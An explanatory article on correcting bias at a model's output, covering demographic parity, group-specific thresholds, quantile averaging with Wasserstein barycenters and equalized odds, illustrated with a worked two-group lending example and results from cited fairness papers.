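# Correcting Bias at a Model's Output: Adversarial Debiasing, Fairness Constraints and Demographic Parity Post-Processing

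## Scores, decisions and the points at which bias can be corrected

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies differences in how predictive models treat groups of people, such as women and men, or Black and white applicants. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use these models to estimate something they cannot observe directly, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and then act on the estimate. One family of methods measures bias in a model's output and corrects it there, either by adjusting the finished scores and decisions or by training the model to produce different ones.

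*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, traces fairness criteria closely resembling today's to the educational testing literature of the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist T. Anne Cleary, for example, asked whether Black and white students with the same admissions test score later earned the same college grades.

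### From a score to a decision

Suppose a lender holds a set of features for each past customer, such as income and credit history, and a label, Y, which is 1 if the customer repaid and 0 if not. The label is only the recorded outcome, and it depends on someone's decision about what counts as repayment. In the credit data that the US Federal Reserve published in 2007, one account 90 days overdue is enough for a person to count as not having repaid. The protected attribute, A, is the group membership across which outputs are compared, such as race or sex.

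A model trained on these records turns a new applicant's features into a score, a number between 0 and 1 that the lender reads as the estimated probability that Y = 1. The best possible score, called the Bayes-optimal score, is the true probability given all the available features, P(Y = 1 | X = x), which real models only approximate.

The lender then sets a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it. Approving a person whose repayment probability is s is a mistake with probability 1 − s, and refusing that person is a mistake with probability s. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold should therefore be 0.5. Unequal costs move the threshold. In an example using the Federal Reserve data, *Classification* supposes that a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns. Approval then pays only if s is greater than 6(1 − s), which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about 0.86.

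Scores can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that a share s of the people with score s have Y = 1. Calibration within groups is stricter because it requires this to hold in each group separately, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay in every group. Even then, it does not guarantee that the score is accurate for any individual.

Ordinary training often produces scores that are calibrated within groups, even without a constraint that requires it. In the textbook's example, an off-the-shelf random forest was trained to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. For this to happen, the model generally must be able to detect group membership, either from the attribute itself or from other features.

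### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a loan. The scores take only three values and are calibrated within each group. The lender weighs the two kinds of mistake equally, so it uses a threshold of 0.5 for everybody.

| Score | Group A: applicants | Group A: repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
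| 0.8 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 160 | approve |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 180 | approve |
| 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 500 | 100 | refuse |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 1,000 | 440 | |

Nearly every statistic in the fairness literature is a ratio of counts from a table like this one.

| Statistic | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | repayers ÷ all applicants | 620/1,000 = 62% | 440/1,000 = 44% |
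| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 500/1,000 = 50% |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 580/620 = 93.5% | 340/440 = 77.3% |
| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 220/380 = 57.9% | 160/560 = 28.6% |
| Positive predictive value | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 580/800 = 72.5% | 340/500 = 68% |
| Accuracy | correct decisions ÷ all decisions | 740/1,000 = 74% | 740/1,000 = 74% |

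"Positive" here means the favourable result, repayment or approval. Papers on predicting default or reoffending often code the bad outcome as 1 instead, so a false positive harms the person rather than benefiting them. This difference regularly confuses readers who move between papers.

The lender is equally accurate for both groups, with 260 mistakes in each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. In group A, it lends to 220 people who will default and refuses 40 who would have repaid. In group B, it lends to 160 who will default and refuses 100 who would have repaid. A creditworthy applicant from group B is therefore more than three times as likely to be refused as one from group A (22.7% against 6.5%).

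The lender's rule doesn't use group membership, so applicants with the same score get the same decision. A given score also means the same thing in both groups. The gaps arise because the groups are distributed differently across the three scores. Positive predictive values differ despite the calibration because more of group A's approved applicants score 0.8 than 0.6.

A gap in base rates like 62% against 44% is not unusual in the datasets researchers use. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists several examples. In the German credit data, 73% of applicants over 25 count as good risks, against 58% of younger ones. In Adult, a standard set of US census records, 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000.

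### Deleting the protected attribute

Withholding the protected attribute from a model, known as fairness through unawareness or fairness through blindness, usually fails to prevent bias because other features can carry the same information. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called this redundant encoding and pointed out that a test on those features can amount in practice to a test for group membership. The best-known form is redlining, the refusal of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

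Sometimes a single feature reveals a person's sex. Using a test for individual revealing values, which averages over a whole column can miss, Sharma (2026) found in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that the value "husband" in the Adult dataset's family relationship column reveals that a person is male. More often, the information is spread across many features. In the United States, visits to Pinterest correlate with being female, but far too weakly to identify anyone's sex. A browsing history contains many such hints.

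An idealised case shows how quickly features that are each weakly related to group membership can together reveal a person's group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and k independent features each follow a normal distribution whose mean differs between the groups by a tenth of a standard deviation. The best possible guess at a person's group is then right with probability Φ(0.05√k), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This probability is 52% with one feature, 69% with a hundred and 94% with a thousand.

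Ceccon and colleagues measured redundant encoding in real data by training a classifier to predict the protected attribute from everything else. They report its AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). They then tested unawareness almost directly. In the training data, they changed favourable labels to unfavourable for members of the disadvantaged group, in the extreme case changing all of them. They trained ordinary models on this data without the protected attribute and compared true positive rates on test data that kept its original labels.

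| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC for predicting the attribute | Gap in true positive rates, original labels | Gap, all favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
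| Folktables (employment), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The Adult model had no column for sex, but it still reproduced a bias deliberately added against women, because the remaining columns predict sex well enough. In Folktables and Compas, where the other features predict race much less well, adding the same kind of bias did not significantly change the gap between groups. A model that cannot tell the groups apart cannot confine the error to one of them, and true positive rates fell in the advantaged group too. Removing the sensitive column is not possible for some kinds of data, such as X-rays, because an image has no column for sex.

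The lender could also delete the proxies, which helps up to a point. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the protected attribute one by one, the planted bias did less damage. But the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, whom *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes, observe that withholding such variables often removes criteria with a justifiable bearing on the decision. The effect on a model's performance varies. In Californian income data, Sharma found that a very low level of schooling was a proxy for one of the census's racial categories, and dropping the schooling column lowered the income model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. That is a modest loss for a single feature, but features that reveal the group only in combination would remain.

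Hiding applicants' groups from the lender above when it makes decisions would change nothing. The scores are calibrated within groups, so once an applicant's score is known, knowing their group adds nothing to the prediction. The lender already ignores group, and the selection rates are still 80% and 50%.

### Data, training and finished output

If leaving the attribute out is not enough, developers have to intervene, which they can do at three points. Pre-processing changes the data before training. In-processing changes how the model is trained. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and adjusts its scores or decisions.

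Pre-processing has the advantage of leaving the choice of model open. If the transformed features, taken together, are statistically independent of the protected attribute, then so is anything computed from them alone. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that altering the data risks destroying legitimate predictive patterns along with the unwanted ones, often with no strong guarantee about how much accuracy will be lost.

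Correcting bias during training can give the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because the procedure optimises for both at once. It requires access to the raw data and the training pipeline, and a technique built for one kind of model may not work for another.

Post-processing requires neither retraining nor knowledge of how the model works internally, which makes it the only option for a firm that has bought its model. The usual objection is that it tends to use group membership explicitly in making decisions, which raises legal questions.

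Research has concentrated on training. Of the 341 publications covered by the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 used in-processing (training methods), 123 used pre-processing (data methods) and 56 used post-processing, with some counted more than once. Training methods are also the most common in practice, but by a smaller margin. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined public code repositories that apply fairness software to real problems. Training methods made up 44.8% of the bias mitigation it found, data methods 37.9% and post-processing 17.2%.

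The stages can overlap. The online textbook *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* gives the example of choosing a threshold, which can be treated as the last setting to tune in training or as a correction afterwards. More important here, two of the main in-processing techniques target the same thing that post-processing adjusts, which is the relation between the model's output and the group, sometimes with the label taken into account. Fairness constraints limit the difference between groups in some output statistic while the model trains. Adversarial debiasing trains the model together with a second one, the adversary, which is trained to infer the protected attribute from the first model's output. Pre-processing can be done before there is any output to examine. Sharma's test, for instance, can flag a feature before anyone has trained a model.

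Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) formally defined this likeness in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They call a property of a predictor oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the protected attribute and the prediction. With two groups, a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no decision, that distribution consists of eight numbers. For the lender, they are as follows.

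| | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 580 | 220 | 40 | 160 |
| Group B | 340 | 160 | 100 | 400 |

These eight counts are enough to check demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, or equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. This is a large practical advantage because the formula behind a commercial score and its training data are often secret, while the score's results can be compared with later outcomes.

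This also limits what oblivious criteria can detect. A lender that scored people on their repayment history and one that scored them on their postcode could produce the same eight counts, and they would then get the same result on every oblivious criterion. The counts also cannot show whether group B's lower selection rate comes from a loan officer's spite or from an inequality that existed before anyone applied. Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this by showing that two situations most people would judge differently can have identical joint distributions, so no test of this type can distinguish them.

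## Demographic parity and how post-processing achieves it

Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, is the simplest of the oblivious criteria. It requires P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) to be the same for every group a, where Ŷ = 1 is the favourable decision. An auditor can check it without knowing who repaid, because the definition doesn't use the label. The lender's selection rates of 80% and 50% violate it.

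The gap is 30 percentage points when measured as a difference, and 50/80, or 0.625, when measured as a ratio. The ratio falls short of the 80% rule, a guideline from the legal literature under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the other group's. Hardt and colleagues point out that the rule is one-sided, since a higher selection rate for the protected group never violates it.

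The gap and the ratio can lead to different conclusions. A firm that hires 4% of men and 2% of women has a gap of only two points but a ratio of 0.5. A university that admits 90% of one group and 74% of another passes the 80% rule with a gap of 16 points. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted. Approval rates of 98% and 95% have a ratio of about 0.97, but the corresponding refusal rates of 2% and 5% have a ratio of 0.4.

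### From decisions to whole score distributions

Equal selection rates at one threshold don't guarantee equal rates at another, so a lender that tightens its standards could lose parity. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines strong demographic parity, which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in every group. A common shortcut equalises only the average score, which is a much weaker condition. If everyone in one group scores 0.45, while half of the other group scores 0.1 and half 0.8, the averages match, but a threshold of 0.5 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second.

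To measure departures from strong parity, Jiang and colleagues average the gap in selection rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The lender's gap is 30 points for any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 and zero elsewhere, so the average is 18 points. They prove that this average equals the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two score distributions. This distance is the smallest average amount by which one group's scores must move to match the other's distribution. It also equals the share of that group's decisions that such a move would flip, on average, if the threshold were picked at random.

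Models with several outputs need an even stronger condition. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a college that predicts both whether an applicant will accept an offer and whether they will finish the degree. Each prediction, taken alone, has the same distribution in both groups. But in one group the same people score high on both predictions, while in the other no one does, so a college with a cut-off on each prediction admits students from only one group.

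### Reasons to want parity

One argument for demographic parity is that the label itself may be biased. If past discrimination shaped the recorded outcomes, a model can predict them accurately and reproduce the discrimination. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts a candidate's market salary. If employers underpay one group, the best prediction of its members' salaries is too low, and comparing predictions with actual salaries will not reveal the problem. Demographic parity compares predictions between groups without using the label, so it can show the gap even when the label is biased.

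Another argument is that a group's share of credit or jobs can matter even if every refusal was accurate, because credit and jobs lead to other things, such as a house or a career. *Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, separates this kind of objection, to an uneven allocation between groups, from the objections an individual might have to a decision scheme.

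Dwork and colleagues reject parity as a general definition of fairness, but they describe a related philosophy behind affirmative action. On this view, measured qualifications may understate the potential of people who had less access to resources, so the strongest members of a disadvantaged group should count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, even if their measured qualifications differ. The methods described below that correct whole score distributions also compare people by their rank within their own group.

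Demographic parity also offers some protection against a hostile decision-maker. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which a minority makes up 10%, and 90% of the minority has low credit scores. If 10% of everyone else also has low scores, a lender could show everyone with a low score an advertisement designed to insult them. This would treat people with equal scores equally, but it would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of everyone else. Demographic parity rules this out because both groups must have the same chance of seeing the advertisement.

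### What parity permits and what it forbids

Hardt and colleagues summarize two objections, which they credit to Dwork and colleagues. Demographic parity allows a decision-maker to select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, and it can rule out a perfect predictor.

Parity can hold even when the selection within a group is bad. Suppose the lender in the table approved the 500 people in group A who score 0.8 and the 500 in group B who score 0.2. Both selection rates are 50%, so parity holds exactly, but 80% of the approved applicants repay in group A and only 20% in group B. Dwork and colleagues call the malicious version a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group to build a case against the group later. They report a milder variant in hiring, where some firms whose interview numbers are audited make sure to interview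 enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones. The problem can also arise unintentionally, when a model trained on little data from one group ranks that group's members badly and the equal selection rates hide this.

This objection is strong against using parity as the only test in an audit, but weaker against imposing it on a lender that otherwise tries to be accurate. Such a lender has no reason to pass over group B's best applicants, though its ability to identify them depends on the quality of its scores.

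The objection about perfect prediction is harder to answer. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would approve 62% of group A and 44% of group B, which violates parity. To satisfy parity, it would have to refuse repayers in group A, approve defaulters in group B, or do some of each. If each group has 1,000 applicants, any common approval rate between 44% and 62% produces 180 mistakes, an error rate of 9%. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives a similar result for numerical predictions. When the average outcome differs between groups, any predictor that satisfies parity must have a large error on at least one of them.

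Hardt and colleagues argue that a perfect predictor can hardly be discriminatory because it represents what actually happened. The strength of this argument depends on the label. It is persuasive for loan repayment, if everyone had the same terms and the records are sound, but much less so for salaries, where a perfect predictor would reproduce employers' decisions, including any discrimination.

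Dwork and colleagues also show why parity is hard to combine with their principle that similar people deserve similar treatment. In the population above, nearly all of the minority has low scores. If a decision-maker must treat everyone with a low score alike and also give the minority the same treatment on average as the majority, there is little option but to treat everybody alike. They therefore propose a compromise that keeps parity but requires similar treatment only within each group. It matches each minority member to majority members who are as similar as parity allows, and gives the minority member the treatment those counterparts get.

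### Deriving the group thresholds

The goal is to find the rule that makes the fewest mistakes among those that satisfy parity. Suppose the lender knows each applicant's group and their Bayes-optimal score s, which takes the group into account, and weighs both kinds of mistake equally. Call the group with the higher selection rate group 1 and the other group 0, and let p₁ and p₀ be their shares of all applicants. Let f be the probability that the lender approves a given applicant.

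Compared with refusing an applicant, approving them adds s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions. The lender wants to maximise

p₁ E[f(2s − 1) | group 1] + p₀ E[f(2s − 1) | group 0]

subject to E[f | group 1] = E[f | group 0]. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constraint into a price, λ, on the gap in selection rates, and subtracts λ(E[f | group 1] − E[f | group 0]) from the total. Collecting the terms for each group gives

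E[f(p₁(2s − 1) − λ) | group 1] + E[f(p₀(2s − 1) + λ) | group 0].

This is largest if the lender approves everyone for whom the bracket multiplying f is positive, which means

- in group 1, approving if s > 1/2 + λ/(2p₁);
- in group 0, approving if s > 1/2 − λ/(2p₀).

The lender raises λ from zero until the groups' selection rates are equal. *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) uses thresholds of this form. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) uses a generalised Neyman–Pearson lemma, from hypothesis testing, to prove that if a rule of this form meets the constraint exactly, no other rule that meets it is more accurate.

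Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) give a shorter argument for why the best rule must use thresholds. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, they consider judges deciding which defendants to detain before trial. Parity means detaining the same share of each group. Whatever that share is, the most useful choice is to detain the riskiest people in each group up to that share, which means setting a risk threshold for each group. By the same reasoning, the lender's most accurate rule is to approve the best applicants in each group, so it never makes the perverse selection from group B described above.

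### The lender under demographic parity

The lender's two groups are equally large, so p₁ = p₀ = 1/2 and the thresholds are 0.5 + λ for group A and 0.5 − λ for group B. Any λ between 0.1 and 0.3 produces parity. With λ = 0.15, the thresholds are 0.65 and 0.35. The lender now refuses the 300 people in group A who score 0.6. Decisions for group B don't change, because nobody in it scores between 0.35 and 0.5.

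| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 93.5% | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| False positive rate | 57.9% | 26.3% | 28.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 72.5% | 80% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 68% | 74% |

Of the 300 people newly refused, 180 would have repaid and 120 would have defaulted, so the lender makes 60 more mistakes. Overall accuracy falls from 74% to 71%. Creditworthy applicants in group A are now more likely to be refused than those in group B, the reverse of the original problem. Nobody in group B gains a loan, a pattern known as levelling down.

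The lender could have closed the gap the other way, by approving 300 of the people in group B who score 0.2. Only 60 of them would repay, so this would add 180 mistakes and lower accuracy to 65%. Refusing someone with a score of 0.6 adds 0.2 mistakes on average, while approving someone with a score of 0.2 adds 0.6. The most accurate rule closes the gap in whichever way adds fewer mistakes, regardless of who benefits.

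### Unequal groups and the use of chance

When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's threshold moves further, because λ is divided by the group's share. Suppose the lender has 4,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, with the same scores as before. The thresholds are then 0.5 + λ/1.6 for group A and 0.5 − λ/0.4 for group B. When λ reaches 0.12, group B's threshold has fallen to 0.2, while group A's has risen only to 0.575. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy now mainly means approving more of group B.

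But all 500 of group B's remaining applicants have scores exactly at the threshold. Approving all of them would raise the group's selection rate to 100%, and approving none would leave it at 50%. To reach 80%, the lender has to approve 300 of the 500, and because their scores are identical, it can only choose them at random. Overall accuracy falls from 74% to 70.4%, and 240 of the 300 new borrowers default.

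*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that the optimal rule uses this kind of randomization only for people exactly on the boundary. Corbett-Davies and colleagues avoid such ties by assuming that scores have a continuous distribution, so that no single value has positive probability, and note that adding a tiny amount of noise to any set of scores achieves this. With added noise, the decision still depends on chance. *The cost of fairness in classification* also covers rules that must work without knowing whether an applicant belongs to the group. These rules shift each applicant's threshold according to the estimated probability that the applicant does.

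Reject-option classification, which Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed in 2012, is one of several heuristics that came before these derivations. The lender picks a band of uncertain scores around 0.5. Within the band, it approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the other. This amounts to a threshold of 0.5 − θ for the disadvantaged group and 0.5 + θ for the other, where θ is half the band's width. The optimal thresholds have this form when the two groups are equally large, but not for the lender with 4,000 and 1,000 applicants, because the band moves both thresholds equally. For that lender, the narrowest band that achieves parity refuses group A's applicants with scores of 0.6, and accuracy drops to 69.2%, compared with 70.4% under the optimal rule.

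Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe another early method, which replaces each score with the person's percentile within their own group and then applies one threshold to everyone. They also describe "local massaging", which equalises decision rates across groups only among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as the number of prior convictions. This criterion is called conditional statistical parity, and its optimal thresholds depend on both the group and that characteristic.

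### Partial parity and estimated thresholds

A lender that accepts a small gap raises λ only until the gap falls to a chosen tolerance, δ. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the Adult census data with an algorithm that estimates the scores and thresholds from a sample, and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions.

| Tolerance δ | Gap in selection rates achieved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.008 | 79.1% |
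| 0.04 | 0.033 | 79.7% |
| 0.08 | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| 0.14 | 0.135 | 80.8% |

With a tolerance of zero, the gap fell from 13.5 points to 0.8, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The gap did not close completely because the thresholds were set using limited data.

Zeng and colleagues also worked out how much error limited data must add. Parity can lower accuracy even when the lender has data on the whole population. With only a sample, the lender also makes errors in estimating the scores and, if the tolerance is tight enough to move the thresholds, in estimating the thresholds. They proved that no method can reduce the added error below the larger of these two in the worst case, and that their algorithm achieves this minimum up to a constant factor. If the ordinary rule already meets the tolerance, the thresholds need no adjustment and the error from estimating them disappears.

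### Averaging the groups' quantiles

Setting a separate threshold for each group corrects only one decision. Strong demographic parity requires changing the scores themselves, and the same problem arises when the output is a number such as a salary. Chzhen and colleagues found the most accurate way to do this, measured by mean squared error, when the model can use group membership.

Two functions are needed for each group. F(s) is the share of the group with a score of s or less. The quantile function Q reverses it, so that Q(0.9) is the score that 90% of the group does not exceed. For a person in group a with score s, the corrected score is

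p₁Q₁(Fₐ(s)) + p₀Q₀(Fₐ(s)).

The method finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the score at that rank in every group, and averages those scores, weighted by each group's share of the population. People with the same rank within their own groups therefore get the same result. Suppose a quarter of candidates belong to a minority, and the salary at the 90th percentile is $60,000 in the minority and $80,000 in the majority. A candidate at that rank in either group would get 0.25 × 60,000 + 0.75 × 80,000 = $75,000.

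For the lender with equally large groups, the corrected scores are as follows.

| Rank within the group | Score in group A | Score in group B | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Next 30% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Next 30% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ties again have to be broken at random, because group A's 500 applicants with a score of 0.8 must be divided between corrected scores of 0.8 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 on the corrected scores selects half of each group, as the group thresholds did. The results match because the group thresholds in the derivation, weighted by population share, always add up to 1/2, so the optimal rule stops approving where the averaged score crosses 1/2. The difference is that the corrected scores also satisfy parity at every other threshold.

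The corrected score no longer means the same thing in both groups. Of the people with a corrected score of 0.4, 60% repay in group A and 20% in group B.

Chzhen and colleagues used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to prove that this correction is optimal. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared distance that scores must move to turn one into the other. The groups' Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of their distributions, is the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of these squared distances from the groups. For numbers on a line, the optimal plan keeps everybody in order, so the barycenter can be computed by averaging quantiles. The weighted sum at the barycenter equals the increase in mean squared error that parity makes unavoidable. For the lender, this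 increase is 0.015, on top of an original error of 0.184.

The proof assumes that each group's scores have a continuous distribution. In practice, Chzhen and colleagues add random noise of about 0.00001 to break ties. Once a base model exists, the correction needs only an unlabeled sample of people from each group. For any base model and any population, the largest gap between two groups, over all thresholds, is guaranteed to be on average at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the size of the smaller group's sample. This bound is loose, at about 0.19 for 1,000 people and 0.06 for 10,000.

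They compared the method with others on five datasets. The table shows their results for random forests, with mean squared error first and the largest gap over all thresholds in brackets. The training-time method is by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu.

| Prediction task | No correction | Constraint during training | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates of US communities, by race | 0.020 (0.45) | 0.029 (0.13) | 0.033 (0.08) |
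| Law students' grades, by race | 0.046 (0.11) | 0.050 (0.04) | 0.064 (0.02) |
| Young people's grades, by race | 0.055 (0.55) | 0.065 (0.07) | 0.070 (0.03) |
| Portuguese pupils' grades, by gender | 3.59 (0.45) | 3.87 (0.07) | 4.18 (0.02) |
| University grades, by gender | 1.31 (0.10) | 1.40 (0.02) | 1.49 (0.01) |

Quantile averaging had the smallest gap and the largest error of the three every time. Its error increase over the uncorrected model ranged from 14% for university grades to 65% for crime rates, where the average outcome differs most between the groups (0.35 against 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1). These errors are measured against the recorded labels, so if the labels reflect discrimination, some of the lost accuracy comes from correcting for it.

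Partial correction is possible here too. Li and colleagues measure unfairness by the total squared distance to the barycenter and let the user keep a fraction α of it. With a single output, the best score under this limit gives weight √α to the original score and 1 − √α to the corrected one. For example, moving every score halfway removes three-quarters of the unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full correction would add. This trade-off looks favorable in large part because the distances are squared. A more recent extension, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), computes a separate barycenter for each value of an additional variable, so that it compares groups only among people who share that value.

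### The least possible error in classification

Quantile averaging minimises squared error for a numerical output. For classification, *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives the lowest error rate that any rule can have under demographic parity, for any number of groups and classes.

They first treat classification as transport. A score is a list of probabilities, one for each class, and a decision is a list with a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the rest. If the lender gives a loan to someone with a repayment probability of 0.8, it moves their score from (0.8, 0.2) to (1, 0). The distance moved is half the sum of the absolute changes, or 0.2, which is also the probability that the decision is wrong. A rule's error rate is therefore the average distance it moves people's scores to reach their decisions.

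Parity requires the distribution of decisions, q, to be the same in every group. For any given q, the lowest error in group a is half the Wasserstein-1 distance between that group's distribution of Bayes-optimal scores, rₐ, and q. The lowest overall error is then

min over q of Σₐ pₐ · ½W₁(rₐ, q).

This is another barycenter problem, except that the barycenter may only contain definite decisions. For the lender, the average error is lowest at a selection rate of 50%, where the error is 32% in group A and 26% in group B. The average of 29% matches the 71% accuracy of the group thresholds.

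The formula also implies that parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has a repayment probability of 0.6, while in an equally large group 60% are certain to repay and 40% are certain to default. Both base rates are 60%, but the most accurate rule approves everyone in the first group and 60% of the second, so parity lowers accuracy by four percentage points. If the same share of each group scores above 0.5, parity doesn't reduce accuracy, even if the score distributions differ. Better prediction can increase the loss. Parity lowers the lender's accuracy by three points with its present scores, and would lower it by nine if the lender could predict repayment perfectly.

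The result assumes that the rule can use the group and may randomize, and that the scores are Bayes-optimal, which real scores are not. Xian and colleagues proved that their post-processing achieves parity however inaccurate the scores are, provided the distribution of scores in each group is known. The additional error is at most the average distance between the actual and optimal scores. With two classes, a model whose probabilities are off by 0.05 on average may therefore lose up to ten percentage points of accuracy relative to the best fair rule. If the scores are calibrated within groups, the post-processed rule is still the most accurate fair rule that uses only the scores, the group and randomization.

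When the distributions have to be estimated from n people, the gap may exceed the chosen tolerance. For continuous scores, with probability at least 1 − β, the excess is at most a constant times

√((k + ln(mk/β))/(npₐ)) + k/(npₐ),

for k classes and m groups, where pₐ is the share of the smallest group. The quantity npₐ is roughly the number of people sampled from that group, so a million records from the majority do nothing to tighten the guarantee for a minority with 200. Halving the leading term takes four times as much data. In experiments on income, crime and occupation data, Xian and colleagues controlled the gap almost exactly where data were plentiful. Some of it remained in a task with five racial categories and five income brackets, which they attribute mainly to a shortage of data.

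### When parity makes learning no harder

These methods train an ordinary model first and correct it afterwards. For numerical predictions, Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, proved that under certain conditions a method designed for parity from the start cannot achieve a faster rate of learning.

In the proof, a method is minimax optimal if no other has a smaller worst-case error over a class of possible populations. Fukuchi's procedure uses half of the data to train the best available ordinary model and the other half to estimate the maps that carry each group's predictions to the barycenter. The resulting predictor's expected squared distance from the best predictor that satisfies parity is at most a constant times the sum of two terms. The first is the error of ordinary regression. The second comes from estimating the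 maps and is (n/ln n)^(−α/(α+β)), where α here describes how well simple maps approximate the true ones and β describes how quickly the set of candidate maps grows. If the maps have smoothness γ in the Sobolev sense, a standard measure of how many derivatives a function has, the second term shrinks roughly as n^(−2γ/(2γ+1)).

The theorem assumes that the learner has no advance knowledge of how the groups differ or how features relate to outcomes, and that the maps neither stretch nor compress scores by more than a fixed factor. Parity is guaranteed only in the limit, as the samples grow. The theorem also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring parity, since it measures the distance to the best fair predictor and not to the truth.

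The term that shrinks more slowly determines the rate. With images, text or audio, ordinary regression is usually the harder problem because the features have many dimensions, while the maps take only one number per person as input. Requiring parity then doesn't change how fast the error falls, and a developer who wants a better fair predictor can improve the ordinary model and leave the correction as it is.

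## Equalized odds and equal opportunity by group-specific thresholds

Demographic parity takes no account of who would repay, which is why it can rule out a perfect predictor. Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that compare only people with the same label. Equalized odds requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y)

to be the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. With a yes-or-no label, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the condition for y = 1. In lending, it means that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, with no condition on those who would default.

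The lender violates both, because its true and false positive rates are both higher in group A.

### Why compare error rates

A perfect predictor approves all repayers and no defaulters in every group, so it satisfies both criteria even when base rates differ. Hardt (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, gives the example of heart failure, which is more common in men than in women, so nobody should want predictions of it to be unrelated to sex.

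The other main argument is that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor predictions from applicants, who can't improve the model, to the lender, who can. Suppose a lender has few past customers from a small group and predicts its members' repayment badly. Few of them get a high score, so the lender turns down many who would have repaid. It has little reason to fix this, because better data on a small group may not be worth the expense. Under equal opportunity, the lender must approve the same share of repayers in that group as in the others. Because it can't distinguish them well from defaulters, it also approves some defaulters and loses money on them, and it can reduce that loss by predicting better. Equalized odds gives a stronger incentive, because one badly predicted group limits how accurately the lender may classify applicants from every other group.

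This argument assumes that the lender responds by approving more people from the badly predicted group. The lender can also satisfy equal opportunity by refusing more applicants from the other groups who would repay, and those applicants then bear part of the burden.

*Classification* discusses objections to equalizing error rates. When base rates differ, the most accurate predictor generally has different error rates across groups, so equalizing them makes decisions worse for some group than they need to be. The textbook replies that higher error rates may fall on already disadvantaged groups, and that if a developer cannot reduce the difference with better data or models, it is fair to ask whether machine learning should make the decision.

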